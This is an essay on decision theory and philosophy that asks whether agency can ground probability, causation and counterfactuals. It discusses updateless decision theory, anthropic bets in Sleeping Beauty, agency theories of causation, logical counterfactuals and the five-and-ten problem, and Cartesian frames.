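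The same question arises for the prior as a whole. If the weight on A measures how much the agent cares about A, an agent in B that pays $100 because of that weight hasn't made a factual mistake. In the discussion of Dai's post, a researcher with a rival theory argues that the choice of prior is partly subjective, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the universes to which it gives more weight, and no prior is best in all of them. Dai had already said that he would find such an answer unsatisfying. An agent that doubts whether 1 per cent is the right weight for A would have no way to determine whether it should pay.

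## Whether agency can ground probability, causation and counterfactuals

If the weight on world A measures how much an agent cares about A, then a probability is a fact about the agent's preferences. Philosophers have also tried to explain other puzzling concepts by facts about choice. Some explain causation by what agents can bring about, and some explain counterfactuals by the options an agent considers.

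Such an explanation grounds the concept only if the facts about choice don't already involve it. For example, someone who explains causes as the things agents use to get results must be able to say, without mentioning causes, what it is to use something to get a result. Decision theories usually do the reverse, taking probabilities and some account of what depends on the choice as given and deriving what the agent should do.

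Even the idea of an option may involve causation. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) suggests that a person can do something, in the sense relevant to decision theory, if some decision available to her would bring it about that she does it. A decision is available if some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right because her direction depends on what she thinks and wants, but someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks and wants.

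"Would bring about" and "would lead to" are causal and counterfactual expressions, so on this definition a theory of causation that starts from an agent's options is circular. To avoid this, the theory has to treat the ability to act as basic or explain it in some other way.

### Probability as care

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four readings of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything.

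| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight measures |
|---|---|
| Only one | belief that it is the real one |
| All of them | belief that the agent is in it |
| All, to different degrees | how real it is |
| All of them | how much the agent cares about it |

Dai's main objection to all four is that the weights seem arbitrary. They should express total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. The Solomonoff distribution, for instance, gives more weight to worlds that a short program can generate, but a program's length depends on the programming language, and the agent has no evidence about which language to use. Appealing to evolved instincts only moves the problem back, because evolution would have needed a starting point too. Dai leans towards the last reading, since people may have arbitrary values even if they shouldn't have arbitrary beliefs. He adds that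 this reading fits well with UDT.

A commenter objects that this reading permits wishful thinking, because if no fact determines the right weights, people could put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out as they would like. Dai replies that people don't choose what they care about, just as they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite value. He asks the commenter to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai says, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter answers that wishing for things has never worked for him, but he concedes that this is much like saying that only one simple world is real, which takes him back to the first reading.

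Dai's reply explains how caring differs from wishing, but it doesn't establish that the weights measure care. An agent's choices depend only on the product of weight and utility. If we double the weight on A and halve every utility in A, the ranking of policies doesn't change. An agent that gives A a probability of 1 per cent and values money there in full therefore behaves like one that gives A about 2 per cent and values money there half as much. Savage's theory separates belief from value by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Without such an assumption, an agent's choices are as consistent with the weights being beliefs as with their being degrees of care.

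The assumption often fails for money, because its value can depend on the event being bet on. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, considers someone who must choose between $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $10 if there is. She may prefer the first offer even if she thinks hyperinflation quite likely, because the $10 would buy so little. Matolcsi therefore tries a prize whose value nothing on Earth could change, a new happy planet far away. This prize works for bets on rain and inflation. But for a bet on whether we live in a simulation, we also have to know whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

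Hilary Greaves has proposed a reading of probability like Dai's for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. She takes probabilities to measure how much a rational person cares about each of her future branches. Quantum theory supplies a natural set of weights for the branches, so they seem less arbitrary than Dai's. But some physicists and philosophers want to derive those weights from axioms of rational choice, and one axiom requires a person to be indifferent between different ways of carrying out the same measurement for the same payoffs. Greaves's reading makes this axiom less plausible, because a person who cares about all her branches may have reasons to prefer one way of producing them.

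### Beauty's price for a ticket

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decisions in problems like Sleeping Beauty without assigning probabilities to where or when the agent is. Each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she makes the same choice each time.

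Suppose she wants to maximise her total winnings. If she pays x for each ticket, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. On Sunday, her expected gain is

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she instead cares about her average winnings per waking, the second ticket after tails adds nothing, and her expected gain is

½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x.

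Beauty should then buy only at prices below 1/2. The first price matches a thirder's odds and the second matches a halfer's, but both calculations use only the coin's probability of 1/2 and what Beauty values.

Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision unless they forget the commitment or have different preferences. In a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, nobody exists on Sunday, and the coin determines whether the researchers create one person or two. For this case he assumes that the history of the problem doesn't matter, so the new people should decide as an earlier Beauty would have wanted.

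If Beauty averages over herself and N other people, her highest price is 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N). This is 1/2 with nobody else, about 0.65 with ten others, and close to 2/3 in a large population. Halfers face a similar difficulty, because in some versions of their rule the right belief depends on which observers one counts as part of one's own group. Armstrong suggests that this group corresponds to the people Beauty cares about.

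The price a selfish agent will pay for a bet also depends on whom she identifies with. Suppose Beauty and an otherwise identical Snow White are the only possible people. After heads, just one of them exists, with equal probability, and after tails both do. Beauty is offered a ticket that costs x and pays 1 after tails. If she cares only about her own body, she loses x with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so she pays up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever of them exists after heads, she also counts the loss of x when only Snow White exists, which has probability 1/4, so she pays only up to 1/2.

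Armstrong extends his method to agents who are not identical using "linkings", which restrict the joint decisions two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, two similar agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma will both cooperate if they believe they will choose alike, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. In anthropic decision theory, an agent accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

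For example, suppose Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance at each waking of liking the ticket's colour, which would make the ticket worth five cents more to her. The belief that she will choose alike at every waking is self-confirming for prices below 2/3 and for prices more than five cents above it. At prices in between, she would buy only if she liked the colour, even if she held this belief, so the belief could be false. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating.

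Armstrong's theory makes decisions without self-locating probabilities, but it doesn't ground probability in choice, because it still needs the coin's probability of ½. An observer also can't infer Beauty's beliefs from her price, since, as Armstrong notes, an evidential halfer generally decides like a causal thirder. The inference is even harder because her price also depends on what she values. Her highest price in each case is as follows.

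| Decision rule | Belief rule | If she values the total | If she values the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | thirding | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| CDT | halving | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| EDT | thirding | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| EDT | halving | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Three of the eight combinations lead to a price of 2/3, and three lead to a price of 1/2. In both groups, some of the Beauties are thirders and others are halfers.

Her bets may not match either belief. Matolcsi lets Beauty choose, at each waking, between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a fresh random number falls below p. Suppose she thinks that eating the same chocolate again after forgetting the first one adds no value. Betting on heads gives her a ½ chance of having the experience at least once. The random number gives her a chance of

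½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = (3p − p²)/2.

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.382. If she thinks that eating the chocolate twice is twice as good, they are equal at p = 1/3. Intermediate views about repeated experiences give intermediate odds, although the coin is the same.

More complicated games don't clearly help. Conitzer discusses one by the philosopher James Shaw, who argues that halfers choose correctly in it and thirders don't, whether they follow CDT or EDT. Conitzer finds that such games introduce coordination problems, which disappear when Beauty's total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from each waking.

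Someone might reply that a belief is nothing more than the bets it supports. Matolcsi is sympathetic to this. He treats anticipating an event as betting one's time on thinking about its consequences, and surprise as losing such a bet. But he concludes that in cases like Beauty's we should ask what she ought to do and stop asking for a probability, which abandons the concept of probability in these cases instead of grounding it.

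### Causes as means

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The agent judges this by supposing that she produces the first event by a free act with no earlier history, and considering how likely this would make the second. Storms often follow a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely, so the falling needle is not a cause of the storm.

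The obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price answer with a comparison to colour. We can explain red things as those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions. This isn't circular, because a child can learn what "looks red" means from examples, without already having the concept of redness. Similarly, they argue, everybody has direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. We can learn from this experience what it is to bring something about, before we have a general concept of causation.

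The reply explains how people could acquire the concept of causation, but grounding causation in agency requires more. When a child shakes a rattle and hears a noise, she may already be experiencing a case of causation. Menzies and Price would then have explained other causes by their resemblance to this one, but would still have to explain what makes shaking the rattle a cause.

Their theory also has to cover causes that nobody could manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but no one can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price reply that intrinsic features of a situation make it possible for an agent to use one event to produce another. A pair of events that no one can control still counts as cause and effect if their situation has the same kind of features as one that an agent can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model of a fault.

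James Woodward objects that the model must resemble the fault in the right respects. A small model may look like a real fault but behave differently. If we need to know which features matter causally before we can judge the resemblance, the account is circular again. Woodward's own theory of causation and manipulation uses ideal interventions, which he defines in causal terms and which need no human agent. He doesn't claim to reduce causation to anything else.

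*Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* by Jenann Ismael uses an account of causation to defend agency. Ismael argues that what science has taught us about causal claims undermines the conception of causes that makes determinism look like a threat to free will. Such an argument needs an account of causation that doesn't already rely on free choice.

### Acts, policies and the opaque box

If effects are whatever varies with an agent's choice, then what counts as an effect depends on whether the choice is an act or a policy. In Newcomb's problem, if we change only which boxes the agent takes and keep the predictor's information about the agent fixed, the contents of the opaque box stay the same, so they are not an effect of the choice. If we change the agent's policy, including the disposition that the predictor examined, the contents change too, so they are an effect.

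An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes on the first view and one box on the second. Menzies and Price's test gives the same result as the first view, because a free act with no history has no connection to anything the predictor could have examined. But that result follows from how they define the test. A defender of policy-level choice can reject the definition, so the test can't settle the dispute between the two levels.

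Counting everything that varies with the policy as an effect of it has odd results. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box's contents become an effect that comes before its cause. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy for tails determines what Omega pays if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, that payment never occurs, so the policy has an effect in a history that isn't actual.

"Varies with the policy" is also ambiguous. People who plan to pet the kitten are more likely to have the parasite, so the probability of infection varies with the policy if we treat the policy as evidence. The probability doesn't vary if we imagine somebody changing the policy from outside. To choose between these readings, we need to know whether the parasite causes the petting or the petting causes the infection. Agency was supposed to explain the direction of causation, so moving from acts to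 policies doesn't remove the circularity.

### Starting from what an agent can test

Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes free choice as basic and builds causation and physics on it. She starts with an agent that can observe, think and act, and considers which statements that agent could prove false.

An agent can refute "I will take action A" at any time by doing something else. The same holds for "I will do whatever this program outputs", if the agent can run the program first. Such statements therefore can't be laws for the agent. The agent can test "If I take action A, I will then observe O" by taking A, but can't make it false at will.

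Taylor explains causal claims in the same way. An agent that can strike a match can test whether a struck match lights. For the law that gravity is constant, she imagines an agent that chooses a height, drops an object from it, and reads a camera's record of the fall. The law predicts the record for every height, so if it is false within the range of the experiment, the agent can choose a height where the record will refute it.

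She then asks what it would mean for the agent itself to run on a computer C. The agent can refute the hypothesis that it runs on C if it could adopt some policy under which its observations or actions would differ from C's. An agent can consistently believe that it runs on several computers at once, which allows for exact copies. The agent cannot calculate C's next action and then do something else, because by the time it has simulated C up to a given moment, that moment has passed and the agent has already acted.

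Taylor reverses the usual order of explanation, in which physics explains consequences and consequences explain what an agent is. She contrasts her view with that of Gary Drescher, who describes a "choice machine" from outside, as a deterministic system whose actions make sense as means to its goals. Taylor argues that science depends on observation and experiment, so an account of physics that leaves out agents has trouble explaining why anyone should believe it.

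A commenter replies that a determinist doesn't claim that the agent knows which function determines its action, and that the universe might be the only computer able to calculate that function. Taylor's argument doesn't rule out this form of determinism, and she herself says that determinism and free will are compatible only because the agent's knowledge is limited.

The word "able" matters more for the grounding question. Taylor explains a causal claim by what an agent could do to refute it, and most of these tests never take place. If nobody strikes the match, the claim that striking it causes it to light is false only if a counterfactual is true, namely that someone who had struck it would have seen it fail to light. Taylor openly takes the ability to act as basic, so her account isn't circular, but it still relies on an idea of what would have happened to explain causation.

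The account also has trouble separating causes from signs. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is never wrong, and an agent believes that it will find $1,000,000 if it takes only the opaque box and only $1,000 if it takes both. The agent can test either half of this belief, and the test won't refute it. In Taylor's sense, then, the million is a consequence of taking one box, even though the agent varies only an act. A causal theorist will object that the same agent would have found $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The agent can't refute this claim by experiment, because it can't make both choices.

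### What a robot could have done

Taylor discusses such claims in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. A robot learns that its source code is A. It then takes action X, although it believes it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X in that situation. Since a program's output is a mathematical fact, a world in which the robot has code A and takes Y is contradictory. A theory of "logical counterfactuals" would have to describe what happens in such worlds, and Taylor doubts any theory could do this for long without running into the contradiction.

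Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows if it takes X or if it takes Y. It reasons with the "if" statements of ordinary logic, which are true whenever their first part is false. Once the robot knows that it took X, every statement beginning "if I took Y" is trivially true, so the robot learns nothing from it.

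An agent that becomes certain of its choice too early can choose badly. Suppose it must take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and has somehow become certain that it will take the $5. The statement "If I take the $10, something terrible will happen" is then true, because the agent won't take the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, which confirms its original certainty. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer who has worked out what the other will do no longer sees options to compare.

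Taylor's second alternative is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y on learning that its code was A, it would have had a different policy, one that code A can't produce. So its code would have been something else, say B, and it would not have seen A. This makes the imagined world consistent, but what the robot sees at one time now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. Taylor therefore has to give up the assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions.

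Demski objects that the world in which the robot has different code may differ in other ways too. For example, an agent might have gone left many times and always received 10, while going right would pay 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having been built as the sort of agent that goes right despite this experience. Such agents might be more common in unusual worlds. If one in ten of those worlds pays 100 for going right and the others pay 5, going right appears to be worth 14.5, so the agent goes right and receives 5, although it had good reason to go left.

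Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to maximise its reward going right and still maximising it. She concedes that the example resembles the smoking lesion problem, and she expects her proposal to have much in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Another commenter suggests changing the code as little as possible, giving the robot a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one form of her proposal, but points out that the proposal doesn't specify which alternative program to use.

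She later moved back towards nonrealism. Policy-dependent source code requires a collection of deterministic universes, one for each program the agent might have. This requirement had come to worry her more than the difficulty of judging other agents. In a later comment she wrote that the idea worked less well than she had thought.

When she changed her mind, she presented a model in linear logic. Using a premise in linear logic consumes it, as buying a chocolate bar uses up a dollar, whereas in ordinary logic we can use a premise as often as we like. In Taylor's model of the five-and-ten problem, the agent has one "start" and two rules, one that turns it into the $5 bill and one that turns it into the $10 bill. The agent can construct a proof with either rule but not both, because whichever rule it uses first consumes the start. Both options exist in the agent's reasoning, although at most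 one can become a fact.

A further rule lets the agent conclude, after taking the $5, that its code M outputs "five", and likewise for the $10. The agent gets this information only by acting, so it can't use its code to rule out an option in advance. If it had a guarantee that M outputs "five", taking the $10 would produce a contradiction, from which the agent could derive anything, including a payment of $1,000,000. An agent that maximises what it can guarantee would then take the $10, so the guarantee would have been false.

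Demski asked what linear logic adds, since this solution resembles an existing one. Taylor answered that her model doesn't need an infinite search through proofs and works even when the agent doesn't know its own code. According to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the five-and-ten problem arises only because researchers use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", so finding a formalism that avoids the problem isn't especially hard.

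Taylor's model explains how an agent that runs on fixed code can still treat its options as open. But the modeller has to supply the rules for what each option leads to. Nobody would dispute these rules in a simple choice between two bills, but in Newcomb's problem they would have to specify whether taking both boxes leads to $1,000 or to $1,000 more than taking one, which is what causal and evidential theorists disagree about.

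### Choice in Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames also take choice as basic. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for its environment, a set of possible worlds, and a function that maps each pair of agent and environment options to the resulting world. An agent can ensure a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does. The agent controls the fact if it can also prevent it.

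We can describe Newcomb's problem with two frames. In the first, the agent can take one box or both, and the environment can supply a full box or an empty one. This gives four possible worlds, and the agent can neither ensure nor prevent a full box. In the second, the predictor is always right, so the environment has only one option. Taking one box leads to a world with a full box and taking both leads to a world with an empty one, so the agent controls the contents. An act-level theorist sees the problem as the first frame describes it, and a policy-level theorist sees it as the second does. The definition of a frame doesn't determine which is correct.

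The formalism does connect control and observation. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one if the fact holds and the other if it doesn't. Suppose the agent in the second frame could take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If the large box were full, the agent would take both, so the predictor would have left it empty. If it were empty, the agent would take only that box, so the predictor would have filled it. Neither case is possible, so this option can't exist, and an agent that controls the contents in this sense can't also observe them.

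Frames can also represent the passage of time. A chess player's options for a whole game are policies, in which her second move can depend on her opponent's first move. To describe her situation after one move, we transfer that move from her options to the environment. She then controls less of the game but can observe her opponent's reply. The same formalism can therefore describe both an agent that chooses a whole policy and an agent that still has part of its policy to choose.

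But "choice" has a very weak meaning here, since anything can fill the agent's place, including the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The function from pairs of options to worlds also gives the world that would result from every combination, including those that never occur. A frame therefore takes counterfactuals as an input, although it still helps to compare different boundaries between an agent and the world.

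### An agent that decides only once

The case for expected utility may depend on agents making many separate decisions, an assumption that UDT gives up. A common defence of expected utility is that if someone's decisions aren't coherent with each other, a trader may be able to sell her something and buy it back for less, or make a Dutch book against her. But an agent that follows UDT chooses one policy, and everything it does afterwards carries out that choice. A commenter in the debate over updatelessness therefore argues that the agent has no other decision to be coherent with, and so no reason for its preferences to have the form of expected utility.

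An agent that ranks policies by their worst possible outcome refuses to pay Omega, because paying could cost it $100 and refusing costs nothing. It also chooses once and never reconsiders, so no trader can exploit a later change of mind. Arguments from exploitation over time therefore don't show that it should have averaged the outcomes for heads and tails.

But even an agent that makes only one decision would be mistaken to choose a policy that does no better than another in any possible world and worse in some. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, each policy has a numerical payoff in each world, and the agent can randomise between policies. Then, by a standard result in convex geometry, any policy that avoids this mistake maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs, for some non-negative weights on the worlds. This sum has the form of expected utility, although the agent made only one decision.

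The result leaves the weights largely open. Neither paying Omega nor refusing is wasteful, since paying is better after heads and refusing is better after tails. If w is the weight on heads and 1 − w the weight on tails, paying has the higher sum when

$10,000w − $100(1 − w) > 0,

that is, when w is above 1/101. An agent that pays reveals only that its weight on heads is at least about 1 per cent. The agent that looks at worst outcomes acts as if its weight on heads were at most 1/101. The result also assumes that a randomised policy is worth the average of its possible payoffs within each world, so it already relies on expected utility for chance events.

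Savage's axioms concern a complete ranking of policies, including those nobody will ever offer the agent. An updateless agent can have such a ranking, but if it will only ever make one choice, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to keep the ranking coherent. It would have to find the axioms convincing in themselves. The commenter thinks some coherence between actions seems natural in its own right, and takes this as a reason to question updatelessness. If all an agent's acts follow from a single decision, it is also harder to understand the agent as many decisions with a shared purpose, as Demski does.

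Dai's UDT agent starts with a program, a utility function, weights on possible worlds that take the place of probabilities, and a "mathematical intuition" that takes the place of causal or counterfactual knowledge. In *Coherent care*, Demski counts the need for a prior as a drawback. UDT can define a best procedure for each suitable problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because each problem may need a different prior. CDT and EDT need no separate prior, since they work from the agent's present beliefs. Demski suggests that the agent's state could include its prior alongside those beliefs, but that would record the prior without explaining it.

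Taylor makes a similar point about utility in her discussion with Demski. She describes a utility function as a way of rationalising a coherent policy. If an agent's policy doesn't maximise U, then U isn't really its utility function. But a decision theory needs a utility function before it can recommend a policy, so Taylor distinguishes the agent's preliminary idea of its utility function from the one its behaviour reveals. The same distinction applies to the weights on worlds. An observer can infer something about them from an agent's policy, but an agent that hasn't yet chosen a policy can't find its weights this way.
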